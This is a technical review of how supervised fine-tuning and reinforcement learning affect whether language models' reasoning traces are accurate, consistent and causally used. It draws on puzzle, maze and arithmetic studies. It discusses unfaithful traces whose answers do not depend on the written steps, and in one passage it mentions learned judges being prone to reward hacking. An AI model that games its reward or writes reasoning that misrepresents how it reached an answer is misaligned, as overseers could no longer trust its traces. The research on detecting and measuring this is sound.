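# Reinforcement Learning and Supervised Fine-Tuning for Faithful Intermediate Representations in Language Models

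## Intermediate representations, faithfulness and the two training methods

A language model is a program that continues text one piece at a time. Given a question, it can answer straight away or first write text that does part of the work, such as a list of reasoning steps, a record of a search, a formula in symbolic logic or a short computer program. Developers train models to write such text because it usually improves accuracy and lets a person or software inspect what came before the answer. The inspection is worth little unless the text is faithful. Researchers use "faithful" for several properties, and a text can have one without the others. The two training methods that most shape the text are supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to reproduce examples, and reinforcement learning, which makes the model's own high-scoring outputs more likely.

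GSM8K, a standard set of school arithmetic problems, includes one about a candle that melts by 2 centimetres an hour. How much shorter is the candle after burning from 1 pm to 5 pm? Suppose a model attempts the problem three times and writes the following.

| Written steps | Final answer | Is every step true? | Does the answer follow from the steps? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 − 1 = 4 hours; 4 × 2 = 8 | 8 | Yes | Yes |
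| 1 − 5 = 4 hours; 4 × 2 = 8 | 8 | No, 1 − 5 is −4 | Yes |
| 5 − 1 = 4 hours; 4 × 2 = 8 | 10 | Yes | No |

The left-hand column holds intermediate representations, which are text that a model writes between the input and the final answer, in a structure meant to set out the work of reaching that answer. An intermediate representation written as a sequence of steps, like these, is called a trace. In *Logic-LM* (2023), a model instead translates a puzzle into a logical form, which is a set of statements in a symbolic language, and a conventional solver computes the answer from it. In *Canonical Intermediate Representation for LLM-based optimization problem formulation and code generation* (Lyu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), models fill in a schema of operating rules and constraints as a step between a written problem description and a mathematical optimization model.

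### Three senses of "faithful"

The output with the sign error lacks **step accuracy**, which requires each step to be true of the input and to follow the rules of the intended procedure. Its answer is right only because the error happens not to affect it. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected such solutions from a small model in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*. One solution cancels the digit 6 in 16/64 to get 1/4. In others, the model writes confused algebra and then states the correct result without deriving it. They also gave 32 questions to the leading models of 2025 and found right answers with unsound reasoning in 4 of 29 solutions from GPT-5 and 12 of 25 from o4-mini. These rates probably overstate the problem for ordinary questions, because they had picked questions on which all of the small model's correct answers relied on bad reasoning.

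The output that ends in 10 lacks **consistency**: its final answer is not the one that the written steps lead to. This sounds like a slip no capable model would make, but training can make it common. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) followed models that reason about images as well as text while reinforcement learning rewarded them for correct answers alone. Reasoning that did not match the answer rose from 6% of outputs at training step 60 to 19% at step 140. Consistency does not require truth, and the sign-error output has it. (Usage varies here. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, call a chain consistent only if it matches the correct chain throughout, which folds step accuracy into the same word.)

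Suppose a tester takes the sound output, changes "4 hours" to "7 hours" in the trace, and lets the model continue from there. If the model still answers 8, its original trace was accurate and consistent, but the answer did not come from it. The trace fails on **causal use**, the requirement that the answer depend on the written steps, so that changing or cutting them changes the answer. Nobody can detect this failure by reading the trace, since the text is the same whether or not the model relied on it.

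Wang and colleagues explain how such a model can arise. If every training example is correct, a model can learn to compute the answer from the preceding step, or to compute it directly from the question and write the step without using it. Both strategies predict the training text perfectly, so the data favours neither. The small models they trained on clean arithmetic learned to use the step. When they corrupted enough of the intermediate steps in the training data, the models switched to ignoring it.

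Tests of whether a model's reasoning trace affects its answer go back at least to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), which cut traces short or inserted mistakes and recorded whether the answer changed. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) points out that cutting a trace shows whether the model needs it, while inserting a mistake shows whether a wrong trace constrains what comes after it. A model might solve a problem with no trace at all and still follow a bad one to a wrong answer.

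Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, turn cutting into a score. They stop a trace of *T* tokens after its first *k* tokens, force the model to answer, and record the probability *p_k* of the answer that it gave after the full trace. They then compare this with the full-trace probability *p_T* and average over every possible cut:

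$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are (here, each is a yes-or-no distribution for that one answer). A score near zero means the model's answer was in effect fixed before it wrote the first step. Yu and colleagues also describe the reverse case, in which the answer depends heavily on a trace too vague or incomplete for anyone else to check.

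Results from these tests need careful interpretation. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that, across 486 medical questions, removing any single step changed the answer less than 2% of the time. This is strong evidence that no individual step was indispensable, but weaker evidence that the trace as a whole didn't matter, because a repetitive trace can lose any one step without losing information. In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) planted flawed reasoning at the start of the trace. To pass, the output had to stay coherent from reasoning to answer both with and without the flawed reasoning, and the flawed reasoning had to change the model's conclusion somewhere. Twelve openly available models failed in 49.7% of cases, mostly on coherence. An output can fail purely because of how the model handled the planted reasoning, so this figure does not measure how often everyday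 answers contradict their reasoning. Under the benchmark's formula, a model also fails if it spots the planted error, says so and returns to its original answer.

*Logic-LM* avoids the difficulty by having a solver, rather than the model, compute the answer from the logical form alone. Consistency and causal use therefore hold by construction, and the only remaining requirement is that the model translate the puzzle correctly.

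### Supervised fine-tuning and distillation

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and repeating this prediction produces an output. Developers first train the model on trillions of tokens of general text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then continues the same kind of training on a much smaller set of prompts with example outputs, as Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, sets out. It raises the probability of each next token in the examples. For a prompt *x* and an example output with tokens *y*₁ to *y_T*, the quantity that training reduces is

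$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

This is the average negative log-probability of the example's tokens, each predicted from the prompt and the example tokens before it. (Lambert writes the sum without dividing by *T*.) A token to which the model gives a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, and one at 0.01 adds about 4.6. Developers leave out any text in the examples that the model should not learn to write. The calculation for *Marco DeepResearch* (2026), a research agent that calls outside tools, included only the model's own tokens, not the instructions or the tools' replies.

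If the examples contain traces, the loss covers the trace and answer together. *Native Reasoning Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines each example as a question, an expert's trace and a final answer, and the objective as the probability of the trace and answer given the question. The formula has no term for truth and weights every token equally in the average, so the 4 in "5 − 1 = 4" counts the same as the word "hours" after it.

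People can write the examples, but this is slow and expensive, so developers often use distillation, in which a student model trains on the outputs of a teacher. The teacher may be a larger model. For example, DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, distilled several small models from its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The teacher may also be an ordinary program. For *Beyond Semantics* (2025), researchers ran A*, a classic path-finding algorithm, on 50,000 mazes and converted its search into structured English, with a line for each square the algorithm added to its list to explore, including the costs it had computed for that square. They then fine-tuned a model on the results. Such a program follows its procedure without mistakes, and because its format is fixed, researchers can write a second program to check the student's traces line by line.

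Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue against the popular term "reasoning trace" because it suggests that the text shows how the model reached its solution. They accept that models do better when trained to write intermediate tokens, but doubt that the tokens mean to the model what they appear to mean to a reader. They prefer the neutral term "derivational trace" for such text, whoever or whatever produced it.

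### Reinforcement learning and GRPO

SFT scores the model on text that someone else wrote. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own outputs, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Training is on-policy when it uses outputs that the model being trained has just produced. *SpecRL* (2026) explains that this lets a model improve on outputs that appear nowhere in a training set. Reinforcement learning also lets developers train on results from a compiler or a proof checker, which SFT cannot use directly. Developers usually start with a model that has already had some SFT, though DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero without any.

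The most common algorithm in this literature is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt it samples a group of outputs, 16 in the training that *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes, and gives each a reward *r*. It then computes the output's advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

The advantage is how far an output's reward is above or below the group's average, measured in standard deviations. Its sign and magnitude determine the direction and size of the update. Older methods train a second large model to estimate the expected reward, but GRPO avoids training this model by using the group's average instead.

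Suppose the three candle outputs form a group, and the reward is 1 for an answer of 8 and 0 for anything else. The mean reward is 0.67 and the standard deviation is 0.47. The sound output and the sign-error output each have an advantage of +0.71, and the output ending in 10 has −1.41. Because the advantage applies to the whole output, training also raises the probability of the sign-error output's tokens "1 − 5 = 4". If all three outputs had received the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group.

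The full objective has two further terms that restrain changes to the model. Clipping limits how much a single update can gain by making a token more or less likely than it was when the model sampled it. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence term subtracts a penalty that grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of a reference copy. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) omits this penalty to encourage exploration, and *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) also omits it.

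### What the reward measures

A rule-based reward is a score computed by fixed code, such as a parser, a solver, a proof checker or a comparison with a reference answer. For example, Tan ran each generated program through the verifier for Dafny, a programming language that checks mathematical proofs about its code. A learned judge is a trained model that scores outputs or steps. Judges can handle work for which nobody can write a rule, but they are prone to reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing what it was meant to measure. DeepSeek gave this as a reason for not using learned judges on reasoning tasks. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the rules for DeepSeek-R1-Zero checked the final answer, or ran the code against tests, and checked that the reasoning was between the right tags, but they did not check the reasoning itself. Because that model had mixed English and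 Chinese, DeepSeek added a reward for DeepSeek-R1 based on the share of words in the trace that belonged to the target language. This rule did not test whether the steps were correct either.

GRPO first appeared in 2024 with DeepSeekMath, an earlier mathematics model from the same company, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). A learned model scored DeepSeekMath's outputs during training. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) credits the success of DeepSeek-R1 a year later with bringing rule-based rewards to prominence. Much of the literature calls training with such rewards reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

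Rewards can score different parts of the output. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, while a step reward depends on the correctness of the intermediate steps. Either can come from code or from a judge. *Marco DeepResearch* uses an outcome reward from learned judges, in which a cheap model scores everything and a stronger one handles the doubtful cases. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) describes a rule-based step reward. For each step, the model must list the premises it uses, the logical rule it applies and the conclusion in formal notation. The output earns the full reward if every step passes formal verification.

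On the candle problem, a reward of 1 for a trace with no false steps would give the sign-error output an advantage of −1.41. It would also give +0.71 to the output that ends in 10, whose steps are all correct, so a designer who wants both step accuracy and consistency has to check the steps and the answer together. Causal use is harder to reward because no check on the finished text can establish it. The trainer has to cut or alter the trace and query the model again, as Yu and colleagues do when they add their truncation score to the reward.

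## Why imitation can copy a step's form without its logic

When a program writes out a search, most of the text is fixed wording. The program copies part of the problem, names a candidate, does some arithmetic and records a verdict, such as "keep" or "drop". The verdict may be a single token, but the rest of the search depends on it. Supervised fine-tuning gives that token no more weight than its neighbours, and the model practises predicting it only after entirely correct text. A model can therefore learn where verdicts go and how to word them without learning how to decide them.

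### A few decisive tokens in a long average

Consider an invented example. Each training trace has 100 tokens, two of which are verdicts, and 80% of all verdicts are "drop". A model that has learned the wording, but has no idea when to keep a candidate, does best by giving "drop" a probability of 0.8 every time. Its expected loss on each verdict is

$$-(0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2) \approx 0.50 \text{ nats}$$

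where a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is the natural one. If the other 98 tokens cost nothing, the average over the trace is 2 × 0.50 / 100, or 0.01 per token. A model that decided every verdict correctly would score 0. On a chart of training loss the two would look almost the same, and the first model would still predict 99.6% of tokens correctly.

They behave very differently when they generate their own traces. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so if "drop" has a probability of 0.8, it is chosen every time. If the verdicts are independent, ten in a row are all right with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. This happens only when no candidate deserved keeping, so greedy decoding always fails when the search has to find something. Sampling from the probabilities is no better, since each verdict is then right 68% of the time and all ten are right only about 2%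 of the time.

Decisive tokens seem to be rare in practice. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025) counts a token as critical if replacing it with another makes the answer wrong, and finds that only a small fraction are. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites a measurement on ordinary text in which 9% of tokens counted as key. How well a model predicted those tokens was closely related to its task performance, while how well it predicted the other 91% had almost no relation to it. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) describes the same problem in a safety classifier that writes a long trace and then a one-word label. It averages the loss separately within each part of the output so that the reasoning tokens don't outweigh the label.

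Averaging the loss over tokens can slow the learning of verdicts, but the training signal from each token shrinks as the model learns to predict it. The gradient on the correct token's logit has magnitude 1 minus the probability the model already assigns to that token, so a routine word at 0.999 contributes 0.001 and a "keep" at 0.2 contributes 0.8. Once the model knows the routine wording, most of the remaining gradient comes from the verdicts. Averaging can also hide the failure from a developer who watches only the loss and stops training too early. If training continues and the model still does not learn the rule, something else must be preventing it.

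### A prefix the model did not write

Supervised fine-tuning's use of the example's own earlier tokens as the prefix is called teacher forcing, and it creates two difficulties.

A correct prefix can reveal the verdict. Suppose the program tries the digits in order and stops at the first match. A list that runs to 9 then always ends in "none matches", so the model can predict the verdict from the list's length without comparing any digit with the target. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) demonstrated this kind of shortcut in models trained to write out a path through a graph. Given the correct path so far, a model can find the next point by following an edge, and only the first step requires planning. The models learned the easy steps this way, which removed the training signal they needed to learn the first step. Models could learn the task when the researchers stopped supplying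 the correct earlier tokens.

The other difficulty is exposure bias, which *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) defines as the mismatch between training on reference prefixes and generating from the model's own. Once the model departs from the reference, it is continuing a kind of text that training may never have covered. In the digit example, if the model writes past a match by mistake, its list runs to 9 and the shortcut produces a false verdict.

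*Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) measured the mismatch in a 4-billion-parameter student after distillation. The student's next-token probabilities after its own text differed from those after the teacher's text, and the gap generally grew with length. The teacher's probabilities diverged in the same way, so some of the growth may come from the two texts becoming less alike rather than from the student accumulating errors.

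### Nine puzzles with program-written traces

*A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (Patel, 2026) is the most detailed test of these ideas on a search task. Patel entered a public competition in which every team fine-tuned the same model, NVIDIA's 30-billion-parameter Nemotron-3-Nano, and could submit only a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter, a small set of added weights that are trained while the original weights stay fixed. For each of nine puzzle types, Patel wrote a Python program that solved fresh problems and narrated its steps, then fine-tuned the model on the narration. The tests used greedy decoding, a limit of 7,680 tokens and real competition problems held out of training.

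| Puzzle type | Model before training | Patel's program | Model after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman numerals | 96% | 100% | about 100% |
| Unit conversion | 75% | 100% | about 100% |
| Free fall | 59% | 100% | about 100% |
| Substitution cipher | 31% | 100% | about 99% |
| Bit manipulation | 8% | 99% | 68% |
| Equations, known operator | 29% | 95% | 83% |
| Equations, unknown operator | 4% | 21% | 18% |
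| Cryptarithms, known operator | 0.3% | 71% | 1–7% |
| Cryptarithms, unknown operator | 0% | 59% | 2% |

The first four types transferred almost perfectly. Their solutions run in one direction, with each step computed from the last. (In the equations with an unknown operator, the examples do not determine the answer, so the program does badly too.)

Each cryptarithm gives a few equations in which randomly assigned symbols replace the digits and each operator symbol stands for an unknown operation. In some puzzles, the numbers are also written backwards. No single equation reveals a digit, so Patel's program guesses an assignment, checks it against all the equations and backtracks when it finds a contradiction. Even an exhaustive search solves only about 70% of these puzzles because about a quarter are ambiguous.

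Patel tried eleven designs for the cryptarithm traces, and none got above 7% accuracy on the puzzles with a known operator. Most outputs ran out of tokens in some designs and almost none did in others, but accuracy barely changed, so length alone does not explain the failure. The failure did not show in the training loss, which fell to about 0.001 per token in one run while accuracy on new puzzles stayed at 3%.

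Patel audited 100 outputs line by line to find out what was going wrong. In one, the model was looking for a product that ended in 4. It wrote "6*4 ends 4", continued to 9, and concluded "none matches -> drop". This error was typical. On lines that eliminated candidates, the arithmetic was right 97–100% of the time, depending on the type of line, but the verdict followed from the line's numbers only 16–57% of the time. (One of Patel's charts gives the upper figure as 51%.) On the most common type, with 390 lines, all of the arithmetic was right but only 35% of the verdicts were. Patel calls this "verdict-as-token", meaning that the model learned the verdict as a stock phrase.

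Guessing at the base rate does not explain these numbers well. A loss of 0.001 is a tenth of what the guesser in the invented example would incur, so by the end of training the model was probably predicting most of the training verdicts correctly, either by memorising the examples or by using cues in the prefix. A model that always wrote "drop" would be right 80% of the time if 80% of candidates deserved it. Patel's model did far worse than that, unless true drops were rare in its traces. The verdicts went wrong when the model had to write its own prefix, which suggests that teacher forcing was the larger cause. A shortcut based on the list's length so far would produce the line that Patel quotes.

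Patel found a more extreme mismatch in the bit-manipulation puzzles. Some training traces opened with words like "Bit" or "Group", whereas the model usually opens with "I". When Patel supplied the correct prefix, the model followed these traces with 92–95% fidelity, but it never started one on its own. Patel attributes this to exposure bias at the first token and advises writing traces in the model's usual voice. The result is still surprising, because the loss normally covers the first token, and a word that starts every trace should be easy to learn. A difference between the training and test prompts could have contributed.

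### Removing the search from the puzzle

If the search is the obstacle, removing it should help. Patel fine-tuned the model on versions of the cryptarithms whose prompts revealed which digits some or all of the symbols stood for. When the prompt reveals all of them, the model can translate the symbols and calculate.

| Share of the key in the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 3% |
| Half | 5% |
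| All | 57% |

The test had only 42 puzzles, and the 95% confidence interval for the full key runs from 42% to 71%. (The 3% figure presumably comes from another test, since no whole number of puzzles out of 42 gives 3%.) The jump is still far too large to be chance. It shows that the model could do most of the remaining work once it no longer had to find the key. The weak result for half the key makes sense if every verdict in the remaining search has to be right. But the full key also shortens the solution and removes the puzzle's ambiguity, so the experiment does not isolate the difficulty of searching. It also leaves open the possibility that some training could teach the search.

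Patel first suspected the model's architecture. Nemotron replaces most of the attention layers, which give a model access to any earlier token, with layers that compress the past into a summary of fixed size. This could make it hard to keep track of which candidates the search has tried. To check, Patel fine-tuned three other models on the same traces. Llama-3.2-3B and gpt-oss-20b, which have no such layers, each scored 1%, against 3–5% for Nemotron, which is good evidence against the architectural explanation. Qwen3.5-4B scored 4%, but most of its layers also compress the past, so its score does not help to settle the question. Since all four models were trained on the same traces, these results do not show that traces written another way would also fail. Patel also prompted two larger models without fine-tuning, and they solved 1 and 0 of 20 puzzles, but this is little evidence of what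 training could do.

The floor on cryptarithms is well established within the study because it recurred across repeated runs. Many of the other findings rest on small samples and single training runs, all from one researcher and one competition.

### Reinforcement learning and self-training

Patel also tried GRPO on the cryptarithms, with an outcome reward. Accuracy ended at 4%. The training code worked, since the average reward was 0.74 on an easier set of puzzles where the operator only joins two numbers. On real puzzles that needed arithmetic, the average reward was at most 0.004. Nearly every group contained only failures, so the model had nothing to learn from.

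This experiment was tiny, with six iterations and a one-dollar spending limit. In a separate test, Patel sampled 32 answers to each of 40 puzzles and found at least one correct answer for 5 of them, so a longer run with larger groups would have had some correct answers to reinforce. The result shows that an outcome reward is a poor way to start when the model almost never succeeds, but it leaves open whether reinforcement learning can teach the search.

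Self-training worked on bit-manipulation puzzles, in which the model must work out a hidden rule from examples of 8-bit strings before and after a transformation, then apply it to a new string. Models trained on three styles of trace that Patel designed by hand scored only 5–6%. Patel attributes this to the person writing the traces, who already knows the rule and so states it without showing how to find it.

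Patel then used STaR, a method in which the model writes its own solutions, a checker keeps those with correct answers, and supervised fine-tuning continues on them. On 500 test puzzles, accuracy rose from 52.6% to 65.6% after one round and to 67.8% after two. The second gain is within the margin of error.

These traces avoid much of the mismatch that teacher forcing creates, because the model writes the prefixes itself. But the verifier checked only the final answer and would have passed the candle solution containing "1 − 5 = 4", so Patel goes too far in claiming it confirmed that a verdict in such a trace follows from its evidence. The model may also have improved largely by finishing in time, since the share of outputs that ran out of tokens fell from 18.6% to 0.2%. Without an audit of the verdicts before and after, the experiment doesn't show that the steps became more accurate, only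 that the answers did.

### Whether a search can be imitated

Patel concludes that for puzzles like the cryptarithms "no faithful forward chain-of-thought exists to imitate". Whether this is true depends on what "forward" means. Patel tested the claim with a program that narrows down the possible digits by arithmetic and by the rule that no two symbols share a digit, but never guesses. It solved 1 of 659 puzzles, so deduction without guessing is almost never enough.

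But a search with guesses can also be written from left to right. "Suppose this symbol is 6. Then the second equation fails. So it is not 6" is a series of true steps, each following from the text before it. A program that solves a puzzle by backtracking can print such a trace, and the trace can have full step accuracy. Patel's models could not reproduce such traces within 7,680 tokens, but this does not show that there was nothing for them to imitate.

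Other models have learned to search by imitation. In *Teaching Transformers to Solve Combinatorial Problems through Efficient Trial & Error*, Giannoulis, Pantis and Tzamos (2025) trained a 42-million-parameter model from scratch on transcripts of a search that guesses, hits dead ends and backtracks. It solved 99% of randomly generated Sudoku puzzles and 99% of instances of a logic problem called 1-in-3 SAT. Their format suits the task unusually well. Each token stands for a whole move, so the loss mostly measures decisions rather than wording, and where several moves are valid, all of them count as correct. The search is also shallow, since one well-chosen guess is enough for about 99.8% of the Sudokus. Giannoulis and colleagues also noticed that the transcripts contain wrong guesses, which next-token training encourages the model to make. Training only on guesses that led to a solution worked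 better.

A result from Patel's own competition is harder to dismiss. In *Teaching LLMs String Matching, Backtracking, and Error Recovery*, Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the same Nemotron model on program-written traces of a backtracking search for the bit puzzles. They reached 96% on 1,602 puzzles, compared with 68% for Patel's best method. Their traces reduce the problem to choosing which shifted copies of the input matter, with each bit written as a separate token so that columns line up. When a choice leads to a contradiction, the trace records it and tries the next option. The model backtracked more than five times on 83 puzzles, but it did not need to backtrack on most.

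The comparison is limited because a program supplied the outcome of each check in the training traces, and the loss excluded those lines. The model was therefore trained to propose and abandon candidates, but not to judge whether a candidate had failed. If the program also supplied the outcomes during the 1,602-puzzle test, the model did not make the hardest judgments itself. The competition did not allow outside programs during scoring.

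In *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?*, Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) test a model's verdict on a state separately from the work of computing that state. They trained small models on traces from a solver for 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of three-part conditions. A conventional program worked out the consequences of each choice and wrote down the current state, so the model only had to choose the next move, or backtrack if the state contained a contradiction. The right verdict depends only on the current state. Yet when they gave an ordinary model the same state after two different histories, it chose the same action only 71% of the time. It had learned to use the path that led to the state, which correlates with the verdict in the training traces.

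Phua and colleagues then trained a model that was blocked from attending to earlier steps, and changed nothing else about the training. When a program cleared the history before each decision, the blocked model solved 93.4% of the problems and the ordinary model solved 4.8%. With the history left in place, the models solved 28.9% and 16.5%, respectively. Phua and colleagues attribute the blocked model's drop to traces that ran longer than those in training. The blocked model's success with the history cleared shows that the solver's traces were good enough to teach the verdict, but the ordinary model had learned a shortcut from them instead. Patel's models may also have learned a shortcut, although nobody has run this test on the cryptarithms.

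Phua and colleagues also found that models could learn depth-first search through a tree once each step listed the branches already visited. In one of Patel's cryptarithm designs, 69% of outputs got stuck repeating an identical attempt, apparently because the model had no record of what it had tried. A trace can contain such a record, but Patel tried counters and symbol tables in some designs without success, so better bookkeeping may not be enough for these puzzles.

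Even a model that executes the search well still copies the program's strategy. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) reports that models trained on backtracking traces can produce long, ineffective traces. After training on a better mixture of strategies, the model scored nearly as well as perfect execution of those strategies would have, so the remaining limit was the quality of the search in the examples.

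Cryptarithms are difficult mainly because the search is so long. By Patel's count, a naive search faces about 50 billion combinations of digits and operations. The winning team moved most of the search out of the trace. It calculated in advance which digits and operations could fit each pattern of repeated symbols, and trained the model to memorise the resulting catalogue of 4,205 patterns. For a new puzzle, the model recalls the candidates for each equation, starts with the equation that has the fewest, and checks those candidates against the other equations. The team scored 92% across all nine puzzle types, and Patel's best public score was 85%. NVIDIA's *Lessons From the Leaderboard* reports that the second- and third-placed teams also divided the work between memory and calculation.

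The winning entry's traces contain a depth-first search, with candidates that fail and branches that the model abandons, although Patel reads the entry as proof that models learn "memorization and verification, not search". The catalogue makes the search short enough to write down. Together with the Sudoku and bit-puzzle results, this suggests that supervised fine-tuning can teach a search when the trace is short and each verdict depends on something written nearby. The training loss doesn't show whether the model has learned the search, so a developer has to check the verdicts in text that the model wrote by itself.

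## What program-checked traces show about imitation

Patel's audit covered 100 outputs, but a program can check thousands when the traces follow a known algorithm. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues wrote such a program for the path-finding algorithm A* and tested models they had trained to imitate its search through mazes. On the kind of maze it was trained on, one model gave valid traces for 98% of its correct paths, and another for 81%. But models trained on mazes paired with traces from other mazes found paths just as well, which started a dispute about whether the meaning of a trace matters at all.

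### Replaying a search

A* keeps an open list of squares it has found but not yet explored from, and a closed list of squares it has finished with. For each square it records *g*, the number of steps from the start, and *h*, an estimate of the steps still to go, which in these mazes is the horizontal plus the vertical distance to the goal. It repeatedly moves the open square with the lowest *g* + *h* to the closed list and adds that square's free neighbours to the open list, until the goal reaches the closed list. The trace has a "create" line for each addition to the open list and a "close" line for each move to the closed list, and every line gives the square's coordinates, *g* and *h*.

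The validator carries out these lines in order on two lists of its own. An invented search from (1,1) to (3,2) might begin like this:

| Line in the trace | What the validator does |
|---|---|
| create 1 1 c0 c3 | Puts the start on the open list |
| close 1 1 c0 c3 | Moves the start to the closed list |
| create 2 1 c1 c2 | Confirms that (2,1) is free and next to (1,1), then puts it on the open list |
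| close 2 2 c2 c1 | Rejects the trace, because no earlier line put (2,2) on the open list |

The validator also rejects a trace if a line is malformed or if the search enters a wall, opens a square that does not touch the last one closed, closes a square twice, or never closes the goal. These are all failures of step accuracy. The remaining check, for consistency, is whether the path the search found matches the plan the model gives as its answer.

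A single error makes the whole trace invalid, which is a demanding standard for thousands of tokens. But the validator seems lenient in other ways, because its published list of errors does not include recording a wrong cost or closing a square while another open square has a lower total, even though A* is defined by always taking the lowest total. A valid trace is therefore a legal search that reaches the goal, but it may not be the search A* would have made.

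### Validity near and far from the training data

For the main experiments, Valmeekam and colleagues trained models from random weights, only on mazes. The models used the design of a small Qwen model with the vocabulary cut to 944 tokens, and had about 380 million parameters. Each trained on 500,000 mazes on a 30-by-30 grid, with the A* trace and path for each maze. The "corridor model" trained on mazes generated by Wilson's algorithm, which have no loops, so only one route connects any two squares. The "cave model" trained on grids with randomly placed walls, which leave open spaces and many routes. The tests used 1,000 new mazes of each of five types, and any legal path to the goal counted as correct, even if it was not the shortest.

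| Test mazes | Corridor model: correct plans | Valid traces among these | Cave model: correct plans | Valid traces among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridors, Wilson's algorithm | 79.9% | 97.7% | 40.8% | 89.0% |
| Corridors, Kruskal's algorithm | 83.2% | 97.2% | 44.6% | 93.0% |
| Corridors, depth-first algorithm | 54.0% | 92.0% | 19.9% | 85.4% |
| Caves, random walk | 0% | – | 62.1% | 85.2% |
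| Caves, random walls | 0% | – | 56.2% | 81.1% |

(The 81.1% rests on a single run. A second cave model reached similar accuracy, but its published validity figures seem to use a different measure.)

Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that trace validity does not reliably predict a correct plan, since otherwise every correct plan would have a valid trace, but this is a strict test. Across all five test types, 43% of the corridor model's plans were correct and 43% of its traces were valid. Judging from the published figures, only a few per cent of its wrong plans had valid traces. Some of this agreement follows from the definition of validity, because a valid trace must contain a path that matches the plan. Even so, validity and correctness are closely associated for this model.

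The link between correct plans and valid traces weakens on harder problems. A separate model was trained on 50,000 corridor mazes whose A* traces ran from 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. On new mazes in that range, 67.8% of its plans were correct, and 87.9% of those had valid traces. On 500 mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, 16.2% of its plans (81) were correct, and 51.8% of those (42) had valid traces. With only 81 correct plans, the true rate of valid traces could easily be ten points higher or lower, but the drop from 87.9% is too large to be chance.

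Trace length shows the same limit. On the kind of maze used in training, the lengths of the corridor model's traces and A*'s traces had a rank correlation of 0.98. On random-wall caves, the correlation was 0.02. Given 100 grids with no maze between start and goal, which A* would solve almost at once, the model found a path in only 5 and often wrote until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens. Through imitation, the model had learned to reproduce the structure of the search on mazes like those in its training data, but it had not learned a procedure that worked on other grids.

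Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, found much the same in arithmetic. They used iGSM, a set of computer-generated word problems in which the generator records exactly which quantities each step needs. They trained 124-million-parameter models from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations. Among correct answers, 0.5% had invalid traces at 15 operations and 31.6% did at 23. In about half of those invalid traces, the format and all the arithmetic were right, but the trace took the wrong information from the problem, nearly always by using the wrong quantity in a step. Like Patel's verdicts, these steps look sound until someone compares them with what they should depend on.

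Puduppully and colleagues also tested an apparent sign of planning, which is that models trained on iGSM compute only the quantities the question needs. The training questions always ask for the last quantity in a chain. When the researchers asked about another quantity in the same problem, the share of correct solutions that contained unnecessary steps rose from 1.3% to 9.6% on a version with many irrelevant facts. Between 89% and 97% of the unnecessary quantities were on the way to the original target. The models still left out most of what they didn't need, but part of their apparent planning was a tendency to work towards the end of the chain.

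### Traces from the wrong maze

To test whether a trace's content matters, Valmeekam and colleagues randomly swapped the traces in the training data, so that each maze kept its own correct path but received the A* trace of a different maze. A corridor model trained this way solved 83.3% of new Wilson mazes, compared with 79.9% for the model trained on correct traces and 10.0% for a model trained on paths alone. The cave model improved much more, from 56.2% with correct traces to 89.1% with swapped ones, and the gain held up when they repeated the training from a different random start. The models trained on swapped traces produced no valid traces.

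A swapped trace does not contain the path, so the model must work it out from the maze. The trace may still help because writing more tokens gives the model more computation before it answers. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that large pretrained models do better on several tasks when meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, comes between the question and the answer. Filler before the question does not help. When the model Kimi K2.5 wrote 25 dots itself, its accuracy on systems of equations rose from 28.7% to 39.2%.

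Extra length is probably not the whole explanation for small models. Alberghi, Demyanenko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning*, trained small models from scratch to find shortest paths through graphs. The models learned the task better from longer traces that explored depth-first and backtracked than from efficient ones, but padding the efficient traces with repeated steps did not help and sometimes hurt. A swapped maze trace also shows which squares are neighbours and how distances work, and a model trained on paths alone sees far less such text. Valmeekam and colleagues did not separate these explanations.

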